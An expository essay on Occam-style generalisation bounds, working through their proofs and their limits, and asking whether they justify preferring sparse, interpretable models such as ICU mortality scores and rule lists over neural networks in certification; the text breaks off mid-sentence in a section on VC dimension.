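# Generalisation bounds for sparse and interpretable models in high-stakes certification

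## The argument for simple models, and the terms it uses

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a learned model may do on new data than on its training data. One family of these theorems, the Occam bounds, gives tighter limits for models that take few bits to write down. Some researchers take this as a reason to prefer short rule lists, small decision trees and sparse linear scores over neural networks. Certification is the formal judgement by an authority or assessor that a system meets stated requirements in stated conditions. The argument for simple models would matter most there, because the people who approve medical devices or flight computers would like a guarantee, and a theorem appears to offer one.

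A hospital that wants to predict which intensive care patients are likely to die can choose between a score that fits on a sheet of paper and a neural network. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, built several such scores using the records of 30,238 patients in MIMIC III, a public database. One of them, GFR-10, uses ten variables. A doctor looks up whole-number points for each, adds them, and reads the patient's chance of death off a table. Holmgren, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial neural networks improve and simplify intensive care mortality prognostication*, trained a neural network on 181,075 Swedish admissions. It has two inner layers of 158 and 67 nodes. If every node in the first feeds every node in the second, as is usual, there are 10,586 weights between those two layers alone, compared with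 about 42 coefficients in the whole of GFR-10.

The Swedish team tested its network on 36,214 patients it had set aside. The network reached an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.85 for SAPS 3, the established admission score. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived. GFR-10 scored 0.813 on its own database, but its patients were different and it predicted death in hospital rather than death within 30 days, so its score can't be compared with the network's. Holmgren and colleagues want hospitals to replace scores based on logistic regression, a standard linear method, with machine learning, whereas Zhu and colleagues call black boxes unacceptable for use in hospitals.

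For both models, an assessor has to ask how often the model will be wrong about patients not yet admitted, and what justifies that estimate.

### Risk, training error and the gap

A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is. For yes-or-no predictions, it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. A score that outputs a probability needs a cut-off before anyone can count its errors. The choice of loss matters. Ustun and Rudin (2015) point out in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* that if the probability of a heart attack is 1%, a model that never predicts one is 99% accurate.

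The risk of a model is its expected loss on new data from a stated distribution. (Risk in this sense belongs to the model and has nothing to do with a patient's chance of dying.) Write $h$ for the model, $x$ for a patient's measurements, $y$ for the outcome and $D$ for the distribution. With the 0–1 loss,

$$R(h) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,].$$

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody knows $D$. What the developer can compute is the training error, the average loss on the $n$ examples used in training:

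$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : h(x_i) \neq y_i\,\}.$$

The generalisation gap is $R(h) - \hat R(h)$. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) call its absolute value the generalization error. The signed gap suits an assessor better, because a model that performs better in service than in training is not a problem.

If somebody fixes a model before collecting any data, its training error is an unbiased estimate of its risk, meaning that the average training error over all possible samples equals the risk. Dziugaite and colleagues note that this equality does not hold in general once the model depends on the sample, as every trained model does. An extreme example is a lookup table that stores the outcome of each of the 181,075 Swedish training patients and predicts survival for anybody else. Its training error is zero. About 18.5%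 of the Swedish patients died within 30 days, so if no new patient exactly matches a stored one, the table's risk is about 18.5%, and so is the gap between its risk and its training error.

In their standard form, the theorems assume that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution and that new cases come from that same distribution. Data from different hospitals do not meet this assumption. Li, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Feature-token clinical transformer for 24-h landmark mortality risk stratification*, trained a transformer, a type of neural network, on heart-failure patients from one Boston hospital. Its AUROC was 0.849 on other patients from that hospital and 0.804 on patients from 208 hospitals elsewhere. The AUROC of GFR-10 rose from 0.813 on its own database to 0.844 on the same multi-hospital collection. A bound that holds for one population therefore does not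 limit how much better or worse a model performs on another.

Last comes confidence. A sample can be unlucky, so no theorem of this kind holds with certainty. A generalisation bound has the form

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \text{penalty}, \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small number such as 0.05 and the probability concerns the draw of the training data. If a thousand hospitals each drew a fresh sample and trained a model on it, the inequality should fail for about fifty of them at most. It does not follow that any particular model has a 95% chance of being safe, or of anything else.

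### The kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. It is sparse if most of its weights are zero. A scoring system is a sparse linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, so that a doctor can calculate the score without a computer. Ustun and Rudin give the example of CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. Physicians wrote CHADS₂ by hand, but algorithms such as the one behind GFR-10 search data for scores of the same form.

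A rule list is a chain of if–then statements in which the first condition that holds determines the prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that the CORELS algorithm found in criminal records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20; failing that, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; failing that, if the person has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A decision tree is a branching series of questions. Each branch ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction.

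A neural network consists of layers of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a non-linear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights. A model is interpretable if a competent person can follow every step from input to output, and opaque if they cannot. Large neural networks are the standard example of opaque models.

### Four properties that people call simplicity

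When someone calls a model simple, they may mean that it has few nonzero weights, few rules or few leaves. They may mean that it has a short description, one that takes few bits in a prefix code (a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another) fixed before anyone sees the data. They may also mean that a person can read it, or that one can prove what it does across a whole range of inputs.

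The Florida rule list has all four properties. It has three rules and takes a few lines to write down. Anyone can apply it, and a short argument proves that it never predicts arrest for someone aged 24 or over with three priors or fewer. Examples like this make it easy to treat the four properties as one.

Counting a model's parts takes some care. GFR-10 has ten variables but four times as many coefficients, because it divides each variable into ranges and gives each range its own points. A model with few inputs is not necessarily sparse. One example is the network that Holmgren and colleagues also trained on only eight inputs, which matched SAPS 3 with an AUROC of 0.851.

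A description's length depends on the code. Suppose the code fixes a list of 49 yes-or-no questions in advance, allows exactly ten of them, and permits whole-number weights from −10 to 10. Specifying the ten questions takes about 33 bits, their weights 43 and a constant term 4 more, or roughly 80 bits in total. The 10,586 weights in the middle of the Swedish network take about 339,000 bits at the usual 32 bits each. But the same function can have a long form and a short one. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a formula with three clauses over $n$ yes-or-no variables that can be rewritten as a single long conjunction over $(2n)^3$ derived variables, or 8,000 when $n$ is ten. Both versions make identical predictions, but only the three-clause version is readable. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore judge interpretability by how a classifier is written, not by the function it computes.

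What counts as readable is the least settled of the four. Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition can exist because the meaning depends on the field, though she thinks sparsity is often a useful measure for tabular data, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A stricter test is simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, counts a model as simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output. A weaker test, decomposability, requires only that each part make sense by itself. A model's type is a poor guide to whether it passes the stricter test. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) does not consider a linear model very interpretable if it has hundreds of features and complex interaction terms. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) goes further, arguing that an unwieldy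 rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Three made-up models show how the properties separate.

The first is a network with a million weights, all produced by a pseudo-random number generator. Once the code has fixed the generator and the network's layout, a 64-bit starting number, the seed, specifies the entire model. This description is shorter than that of the ten-question score. Yet the model has a million nonzero weights, nobody can read it, and proving anything about its behaviour is as hard as for any other network of its size. It would almost certainly predict badly, but that would show up in its training error and wouldn't change the length of its description.

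The second is a list of 5,000 rules, each as plain as the ones from Florida. At 40 bits a rule, its description takes 200,000 bits. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) both say that a person cannot simulate such a model, however simple its individual rules are. A computer, though, can prove things about it fairly easily. If the rules do not overlap, as the leaves of a tree never do, the computer can check them one at a time and report whether any of them ever gives a forbidden output. Some models fall between these extremes. A tree with 4,096 leaves can be only twelve questions deep, so a nurse could easily follow any single decision without understanding the whole tree. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model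 and the other on the work needed to make a single prediction.

The third is a score with five terms, each the output of a separate neural network that processes one kind of data, such as the chest X-ray or the heart trace. The score looks sparse because it has five nonzero weights, but a full description has to include the five networks, and a proof about the score has to account for them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* requires that every input to a decomposable model be readily interpretable, and the outputs of these networks are not. In practice, the word "interpretable" is used less strictly. Rudin applies it to a bird classifier that adds up weighted similarities between parts of a photograph and prototypes such as a typical head or throat, although a network computes the similarities. A definition that required the whole path from input to output to be interpretable would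 exclude this classifier.

### The argument in five premises

The case for simple models in certification then runs like this.

1. A short description guarantees a small generalisation gap.
2. Sparse and rule-based models have short descriptions.
3. Opaque networks do not.
4. Sparse and rule-based models are available without a loss of accuracy that outweighs the gain.
5. A guaranteed small gap is what certification needs.

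Therefore, where an authority must certify behaviour, developers should prefer sparse and rule-based models.

This argument is a composite, because its proponents tend to state the parts separately. Ustun and Rudin come closest to stating all of it. They prove an Occam bound for linear models with whole-number weights and remark that it gives a motive for using such models "without necessarily expecting a loss in predictive accuracy". That covers the first two premises and some of the fourth, but not certification. Rudin defends the fourth premise at length, particularly for high-stakes decisions, but expressly declines to argue from Occam's razor. She argues instead that data often permit many different models of about equal accuracy, and that at least one of these is likely to be interpretable.

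The premises are also different kinds of claims. The first is mathematical, and "small" in it means small for a given amount of data. The second and third concern codes. The fact that engineers usually store networks in millions of bits does not establish the third, because some other code might describe the same network in far fewer bits. The fifth concerns what authorities require.

The fourth premise involves a trade-off between training error and the guaranteed gap, which an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a score has a training error of 12% and a guaranteed gap of at most 3 percentage points, while a network has a training error of 8% and a guaranteed gap of at most 10 points. The assessor can then rely on an error of at most 15% for the score and 18% for the network, so the score has the better guarantee despite its higher training error. If the network's training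 error were 4%, its bound would be 14% and it would have the better guarantee.

The first premise uses only one of the four properties, the short description. The guarantee on the gap would be slightly tighter for the million-weight network with the 64-bit name than for the ten-question score, even though nobody could read the network. Any good reason to want a model that people can read, or one that can be checked by proof, must therefore come from something other than the bound.

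## The Occam bound and its proof

The first premise, that a short description guarantees a small generalisation gap, is a theorem, and its proof uses little more than the probability of coin flips. Suppose a developer has the records of 10,000 patients. Before looking at any of them, she writes down 1,024 candidate rules for predicting death. She then picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the records. An assessor wants to know how far that rule's error rate on new patients could exceed its error rate on the recorded ones.

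### One model, fixed in advance

It helps to begin with a single rule $h$ that nobody used the data to choose. Each patient is then like one flip of a biased coin, which comes up "error" with probability $p = R(h)$. The training error $\hat R(h)$ is the share of errors in $n$ flips. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share falls far below $p$:

$$P\,[\,R(h) - \hat R(h) \ge t\,] \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

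Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives a proof for coin flips. Let $K$ be the number of errors and $q = p - t$. The unlucky event is $K \le nq$, which for any $\lambda > 0$ is the same event as $e^{-\lambda K} \ge e^{-\lambda nq}$. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a level $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$. The probability of the unlucky event is therefore at most $e^{\lambda nq}$ times the mean of $e^{-\lambda K}$. Because the flips are independent, that mean is a product of $n$ equal factors, and the limit becomes

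$$e^{\lambda nq}\,(1 - p + p\,e^{-\lambda})^n.$$

The best choice of $\lambda$ turns this into $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)}$, where

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q\,[\,\ln q - \ln p\,] + (1-q)\,[\,\ln(1-q) - \ln(1-p)\,]$$

measures how different two coins are. This quantity is never less than $2(p-q)^2 = 2t^2$, and putting in $2t^2$ gives Hoeffding's inequality.

Now set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

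$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 patients and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. It does not depend on the distribution of patients or the true error rate. The same argument works for losses other than 0 and 1 if their range is limited. For example, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) allows any loss within an interval of width $\Delta$, which multiplies the penalty by $\Delta$.

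The Occam bound relies heavily on independence. Langford calls independent draws from one distribution the only unverifiable assumption in his framework, and his example, weather on different days, satisfies it only roughly. Hospital records can also violate it, for instance when one patient appears five times.

### Why the same formula fails for a chosen model

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares learning to picking an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. A single poor archer is unlikely to hit the bullseye, but if enough poor archers shoot, one of them will probably hit it and be picked.

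Suppose each of the 1,024 rules guesses by its own coin tosses, so that each has a risk of 50%, and suppose the sample contains only ten patients. For a single fixed rule, the formula above correctly puts the gap below 39 percentage points with probability at least 95%. The gap exceeds that limit only if the rule makes at most one error, which happens with probability 11/1,024, or about 1%. But in more than 99.99% of samples, the best of the 1,024 rules makes at most one error, so a developer who applied the formula to that rule would be wrong nearly every time.

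Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each rule separately, so few samples are misleading about any given rule. But different samples are misleading about different rules, and picking the rule with the lowest training error amounts to searching for one that this sample is misleading about.

The remedy is to make the limit hold for all the rules simultaneously, so that it no longer matters which one the developer picks. This takes the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If there are $M$ rules, allow each a failure probability of $\delta/M$. The probability that any of them fails is then at most $\delta$. Replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/M$ in the formula for one rule gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $h$ among the $M$,

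$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the developer with 10,000 patients, $\ln 1024 = 6.93$ and $\ln 20 = 3.00$, so the penalty is $\sqrt{9.93/20000} = 0.022$, or about 2.2 percentage points. If her chosen rule has a training error of 12%, the assessor can rely on a risk of at most 14.2%. The penalty is about one percentage point larger than it would be for a single rule fixed in advance, because she chose freely among 1,024 rules.

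The penalty grows slowly with the size of the class, because $M$ enters through its logarithm. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that making a class a million times larger adds only about 20 to the base-2 logarithm of its size. Here that would raise the penalty from 2.2 points to 3.4.

The union bound can also be loose. It adds up the failure probabilities as if no two rules failed on the same sample, whereas similar rules tend to fail together. Seldin therefore remarks that the richness of the set matters, rather than the number of rules in it. If all 1,024 rules are the same rule under different names, the penalty should be 1.2 points.

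### Unequal shares, set by a code

A developer willing to consider decision trees of any size has infinitely many candidate models, so an equal share of $\delta$ for each would be zero. The union bound only requires the shares to add up to at most $\delta$, so they can be unequal. We can give model $h$ the share $\delta P(h)$, where the weights $P(h)$, called the prior, add up to at most one.

A prefix code supplies such weights. Take four models with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, none of which is the beginning of another. Their lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and

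$$2^{-1} + 2^{-2} + 2^{-3} + 2^{-3} = 1.$$

Kraft's inequality is $\sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le 1$, where the sum is over all models and $L(h)$ is the length of the codeword for $h$ in any prefix code. Suppose we record a series of fair coin flips as 0s and 1s. The series begins with a particular codeword of length $L$ with probability $2^{-L}$. It can't begin with two different codewords, because one would then be the beginning of the other, which a prefix code does not allow. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most one.

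Without the prefix condition, a code could use all $2^L$ strings of every length $L$. Each length would then contribute 1 to the sum, which would grow without limit. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) avoids this by counting a string of $L$ bits as $L + 2\log_2 L + 1$ bits. The strings of length $L$ then contribute $1/(2L^2)$ in total, and the sum over all lengths is $\pi^2/12$, or about 0.82. A ten-bit string counts as 17.6 bits under this scheme. The 1,024 rules do not need this adjustment, because their codewords all have ten bits and so already form a prefix code.

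Everything needed for the bound is now in place. Give each model the share $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$. In Hoeffding's inequality for that model, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes

$$\ln\frac{1}{\delta\,2^{-L(h)}} = L(h)\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

By the union bound and Kraft's inequality, the probability that any model at all breaks its limit is at most $\delta$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every model $h$ at once,

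$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the Occam bound. If every codeword has ten bits, $L(h)\ln 2 = \ln 1024$ and the bound is the earlier one for a finite class. With an uneven code, a rule that has a three-bit name gets a penalty of 1.6 points from the same 10,000 patients, and one with a hundred-bit name gets 6.0. Somebody has to receive the long names, since Yang and colleagues note that at most $2^k$ models can have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer. (Whether the models with short names are simple in any other sense is a separate question.)

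### Models that make no training errors

When a model makes no errors on the training data, the guarantee improves a great deal, and the proof gets easier. A fixed model with a risk above $\varepsilon$ classifies $n$ independent examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Set this equal to the model's share, $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$, and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model with zero training error has

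$$R(h) \le \frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Unlike the general form, this bound has no square root and no 2 in the denominator. For a ten-bit rule and 10,000 patients, the limit is 0.1%. A limit of 1% requires 993 patients, whereas the general form requires about 49,600 to guarantee a gap of one percentage point.

The table gives both forms for 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Description length | Largest gap, any training error | Largest risk, zero training error |
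|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1.6 points | 0.05% |
| 10 bits | 2.2 points | 0.10% |
| 100 bits | 6.0 points | 0.72% |
| 1,000 bits | 18.7 points | 7.0% |
| 10,000 bits | 58.9 points | 69% |

Past about 14,400 bits, even the zero-error form is vacuous.

Yang and colleagues use the zero-error form to analyse a learner that always returns the shortest model consistent with the data. If some perfect rule has a description of $k$ bits, this learner returns a model of at most $k$ bits, so the guarantee holds with $k$ in place of $L(h)$. The learner doesn't need to be given the perfect rule or its length.

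No ten-bit rule is going to predict 10,000 deaths and survivals without a mistake. But there is a middle ground. With few errors the count $K$ varies less from sample to sample, and Hoeffding's inequality ignores this. Among the approximations Langford lists is one that uses it. Writing $A$ for $L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)$, it gives

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat R(h)\,A}{n}} + \frac{2A}{n}.$$

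For a ten-bit rule with a training error of 1%, this limits the risk to 1.6%, compared with 3.2% from the general form. At a training error of 12%, the two bounds are close, at 13.7% and 14.2%.

### What $\delta$ measures

As before, $\delta$ refers to the draw of the sample, not the probability that one particular rule is bad. In the Occam bound, a single $\delta$ covers every model on the list. With $\delta = 0.05$, the developer has at most a 5% chance of drawing records for which at least one model's risk exceeds its limit. Once she has the records and has chosen a rule, the rule's risk and its limit are both fixed, so whether the risk exceeds the limit is no longer random.

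This matters to an authority that sees many applications. Among 1,000 applications, as among the thousand hospitals earlier, at most 50 bounds will be false on average. If the authority approves only applicants with very low bounds, and only 50 qualify, the theorem allows all 50 of those bounds to be false. When most of the models are poor, a false bound is more likely than a true one to be very low.

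Reducing $\delta$ from 5% to one in a million raises the penalty for a ten-bit rule only from 2.2 points to 3.2, and lowers the expected number of false bounds among the 1,000 applications to at most 0.001. An authority that worries about this kind of selection therefore has little reason to accept a $\delta$ of 5%.

### Why the code must come first

The union bound needs a list of events, each with its share of $\delta$, fixed before the data are drawn. The developer may use the data freely to choose a model from the list, and may also consider description length, but she may not use the data to decide which models get short codewords.

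The Occam bound requires a code fixed before the sample is drawn. The lookup table of 181,075 Swedish patients, which has zero training error and a risk of about 18.5%, shows why. Suppose its owner builds the table and then devises a code in which the single bit 0 means "this table". The zero-error formula then limits its risk to 0.002%. The arithmetic is correct, but the theorem does not apply, because a different sample would have produced a different table and the owner would have given the one-bit name to that one instead. Under a code fixed beforehand, the table's description has to include its contents. *Occam's Razor*, a chapter in Kearns and Vazirani's 1994 textbook on learning theory, gives the length as $d+1$ bits per example if each example has $d$ yes-or-no measurements. The limit on the risk is then more than $(d+1)\ln 2$, which is above 100% even when $d$ is one, however many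 patients the table holds.

The class of models must also be fixed before the developer sees the records. If she scans them for promising age cut-offs and only then writes down her 1,024 rules, ten bits is too few, because other records would have led her to write down other rules. The loss must be chosen in advance too. If she calculates her results with eight losses and reports the most flattering, the bound must account for all eight.

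An analyst can allow for several losses or codes if she chooses them before seeing the data. Dividing $\delta$ equally among eight losses loosens the bound as much as adding three bits to each model's description, and hedging between two codes adds one bit. Langford puts the word "prior" in quotation marks because the weights do not have to express anybody's beliefs. If they favour the wrong models, the bound is loose but still holds.

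Langford describes the procedure as an exchange between a learner and a verifier, in which the learner commits to the prior before anyone draws the examples. An assessor could require this by having the developer submit the code before data collection starts. This is harder with a public database such as MIMIC III, because anyone who designs a code today may have read papers based on the same records.

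### From the 1987 theorem to the 2005 tutorial

The result began as a theorem about efficient algorithms. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined learning a class of rules as finding, in a reasonable amount of computing time, a rule that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its risk is small with high probability. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with any set of observations gives a learning algorithm in Valiant's sense. They called such methods Occam algorithms.

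The "nearly shortest" condition is generous, because the textbook version lets the description grow with the number of examples $m$, as long as it grows no faster than $m^\beta$ for some $\beta$ below one. *Occam's Razor* proves the theorem by the zero-error argument above, multiplying $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ by the number of possible bad rules. The number of examples required goes to infinity as $\beta$ approaches one, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the lookup table, whose description grows in proportion to $m$.

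A partial converse also holds. According to Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, Board and Pitt showed in 1990 that if a class is learnable, and adding a list of exceptions to any rule in the class gives another rule in the class, then an Occam algorithm can learn it. In their version the length of the rule depended on $\delta$, and Keinath-Esmail removed that dependence.

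The argument so far assumes noiseless, independent samples, which is how Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe the setting in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*. But two intensive care patients with identical measurements may well have different outcomes. Langford's 2005 version does not assume that a perfect rule exists, and it allows any prior and any distribution over inputs and outcomes. It also replaces Hoeffding's inequality with exact binomial probabilities, which are easy to compute. In his example, a rule that always predicts "no rain" has a prior weight of 0.1 and is wrong on 38 of 100 training days. With $\delta = 0.1$ split between an upper and a lower limit, the Hoeffding form puts the rule's risk between 22% and 54%, and the exact form puts it between 26% and 51%.

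He also proved that the exact form cannot be much improved in general. For any prior, sample size and $\delta$, he constructed a learning problem in which the risk of some model reaches or exceeds its limit with probability at least $\delta - \delta^2$, or 4.75% when $\delta$ is 5%. Each model in that problem uses a different input, and the inputs' errors are independent, so the models' limits almost never fail together and the union bound is nearly exact. A tighter guarantee needs more information, such as how similar the models are.

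### PAC-Bayes bounds

One way to use that information is to bound the risk of a random choice among models. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) credits the first PAC-Bayes bounds to David McAllester, following work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson. Fix a prior $P$ before seeing the data. Afterwards choose any distribution $Q$ over the models, and draw a fresh model from $Q$ for each prediction. Let $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ be the average risk and average training error under $Q$. In the form that follows from Langford's version, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

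$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the average of $\ln\,(Q(h)/P(h))$ over models drawn from $Q$, replaces the code length. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one model and $P(h) = 2^{-L(h)}$, the divergence is exactly $L(h)\ln 2$, and the result is the Occam bound with an extra $\ln(n+1)$. If $Q$ spreads its probability evenly over 64 of the 1,024 rules, the divergence is $\ln 16$, or four bits, compared with ten for a single rule. The same formula covers models with continuous weights, where any exact setting has a prior probability of zero and a code for single models would need infinitely many bits. The guarantee applies to the random choice of model, so it does not automatically cover one fixed model that a hospital draws from $Q$ and installs.

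## Whether the bound favours simplicity

The Occam bound gives a tighter guarantee to a model with a short name, and the developer decides which models get the short names. The bound favours rule lists if she gives the short names to them, but the proof also allows her to give those names to large neural networks.

### A million arbitrary networks

Suppose that a developer draws up a list of 1,048,576 networks before she sees any patient records. Each network has a million weights, and she can set them however she likes, even by rolling dice. Because $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, a network's position on the list names it in 20 bits. She then receives 10,000 records and picks the network that makes the fewest errors on them. With $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is

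$$\sqrt{\frac{20\ln 2 + \ln 20}{20000}} = 0.029.$$

So with probability at least 95%, no network on the list has a risk more than 2.9 percentage points above its training error. A rule list with a 20-bit name gets the same guarantee.

At 32 bits per weight, each of these networks takes 32 million bits to store, and the whole list takes about four terabytes. Neither size affects the calculation, because she fixed the list before anyone drew the sample.

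The guarantee limits how far a network's true risk can exceed its error rate on the records, but it doesn't ensure that any of the networks is accurate. If their answers are no better than independent coin tosses, the best of the million networks will typically be wrong on about 47.6% of the records. Adding the 2.9-point margin gives a bound of 50.5%, and the true risk is 50%. The list could instead consist of a million networks that other teams had trained on other hospitals' records. Some of those might be accurate, and the same margin would apply to them.

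Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, argued against the usual reading of the theorem. There are few short bit strings, so a developer who considers only short descriptions is searching a small set of rules, and the guarantee comes from the small size of that set. A small set of elaborate rules would give just as good a guarantee. In his example, someone numbers all possible classification rules and keeps only those whose number is $m^{m^m}$, where $m$ is a prime no larger than the sample size. For $m = 7$, that number is about 696,000 digits long. With 10,000 examples there are 1,229 such primes, and if one of these rules fits every example, its risk is at most about 0.1%, the same limit as for a ten-bit rule.

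One weakness of the example is that a very short program can calculate $7^{7^7}$, so these rules do have short descriptions in a general-purpose programming language. Shalizi adds that a random set of rules of the same density would serve equally well, and that version avoids the problem. So does the list of networks with random weights, since almost none of them has a description much shorter than its weights.

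Judea Pearl remarked in 1978 that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", because an arbitrary set with the same number of hypotheses would give identical results (quoted in Sterkenburg, 2023, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*). A class of models with short descriptions has to be small, but a small class can consist entirely of complicated models.

### Short in which language?

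Someone who wants to defend the razor could answer that the developer should measure length in a reasonable language, and that a private list of networks isn't one. The trouble is that the theorem cannot tell a reasonable language from an unreasonable one. As Sterkenburg notes, for any hypothesis that is simple in one language we can design another in which it is complex. Take any prefix code that covers both rule lists and networks, and swap the codeword of the Florida rule list with that of some enormous network. The weights still add up to the same total, so the bound is as valid as before. A code that gave the shortest names to rules whose wording contains the fewest letter e's would also be valid. (Shalizi uses a preference for few e's to ask why simplicity should be a better guide to the truth.)

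The standard attempt to escape this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a general-purpose language. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are two such languages. A program in $B$, together with an interpreter for $B$ written in $A$, makes a program in $A$. Therefore

$$K_A(h) \le K_B(h) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on the model $h$. With unlimited data the constant stops mattering, because the penalty divides it by $n$.

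With 10,000 patients, the length of the interpreter matters a great deal. A 20-bit model alone has a penalty of 2.9 points. Adding a 1,000-bit interpreter, only about 125 characters of text, raises the penalty to 18.8 points, and getting back to 2.9 would take about 421,000 patients. With a 10,000-bit interpreter and the original 10,000 patients, the penalty is 59 points.

The invariance theorem also doesn't limit the size of the constant. Let $B$ be an ordinary programming language with the million networks built in as a library. It can still run any program, so the theorem applies to it, but an interpreter for $B$ has to contain the library, which is about 34 trillion bits long. The description length of any one network on the list typically differs by about 32 million bits between the two languages, and it would take more than a billion patients to reduce the effect of that difference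 on the bound to ten percentage points.

In practice people often share a language. In Sterkenburg's example of fitting a curve, almost everybody regards a straight line as simpler than a quadratic, and the class of straight lines is also smaller. He thinks such conventions might help explain why a preference for simple models usually works. But in his view they don't justify the preference, because the theory does not force individually simple models and small classes to go together.

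The bound holds for any language the developer commits to in advance, so her choice of language amounts to a bet about which models will fit.

### What learning theory can justify

In the late 1990s the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two claims that are both called Occam's razor. The first is that we should prefer the simpler model because simplicity is desirable in itself. An authority could accept this without a theorem, for instance because its staff have to read the model. The second is that when two models have the same training error, the simpler one is likely to have the lower risk.

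Domingos rejected this claim about accuracy, on which the case for simple models in certification seems to rest. He appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that for every domain where the simpler of two models is more accurate, there is another where the reverse holds. In the passages that Sterkenburg quotes, Domingos also says that results like the Occam bound show that if we choose a small set of models before looking at the data, and one of them happens to fit, we can be confident that it will go on fitting. The theory doesn't help us choose the set. When training errors are equal, the Occam bound does give the model with the shorter name a smaller upper limit on its risk, but the risk itself may not be lower.

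Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, attacked the 1987 theorem on similar grounds by proving a parallel theorem. According to Sterkenburg, Herrmann's theorem concerns an "Anti-Occam algorithm" that selects small sets of complex hypotheses. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* replies that Herrmann left out parts of the definition that rule out Anti-Occam algorithms. Shalizi, in a note added to his page, sympathises with much of this reply but thinks it unfair to call Herrmann's algorithms ill-defined. He says they depend on how one represents the hypotheses, as do the original Occam algorithms.

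This dispute matters less to an assessor than it may seem. It concerns Occam algorithms, whereas the bound applies to the developer's model however she found it. And *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* defends these algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, without claiming to restore the razor as a guide to truth.

The most careful defence is Sterkenburg's own, which treats simplicity as a property of the class of models rather than of a single model. A class shatters a set of patients if, for every way of labelling them, some model in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension of the class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Rules of the form "predict death if the patient is older than some cut-off" can label a single patient either way, but no such rule predicts death for the younger of two patients and survival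 for the older, so the VC dimension of this class is 1.

VC dimension does not always correspond to the number of parameters. The curves $\sin \alpha x$ have one parameter, $\alpha$, but choosing it suitably lets them separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, so their VC dimension is infinite.

The fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory says that a method can guarantee to find nearly the best model in a class, whatever the distribution, exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to

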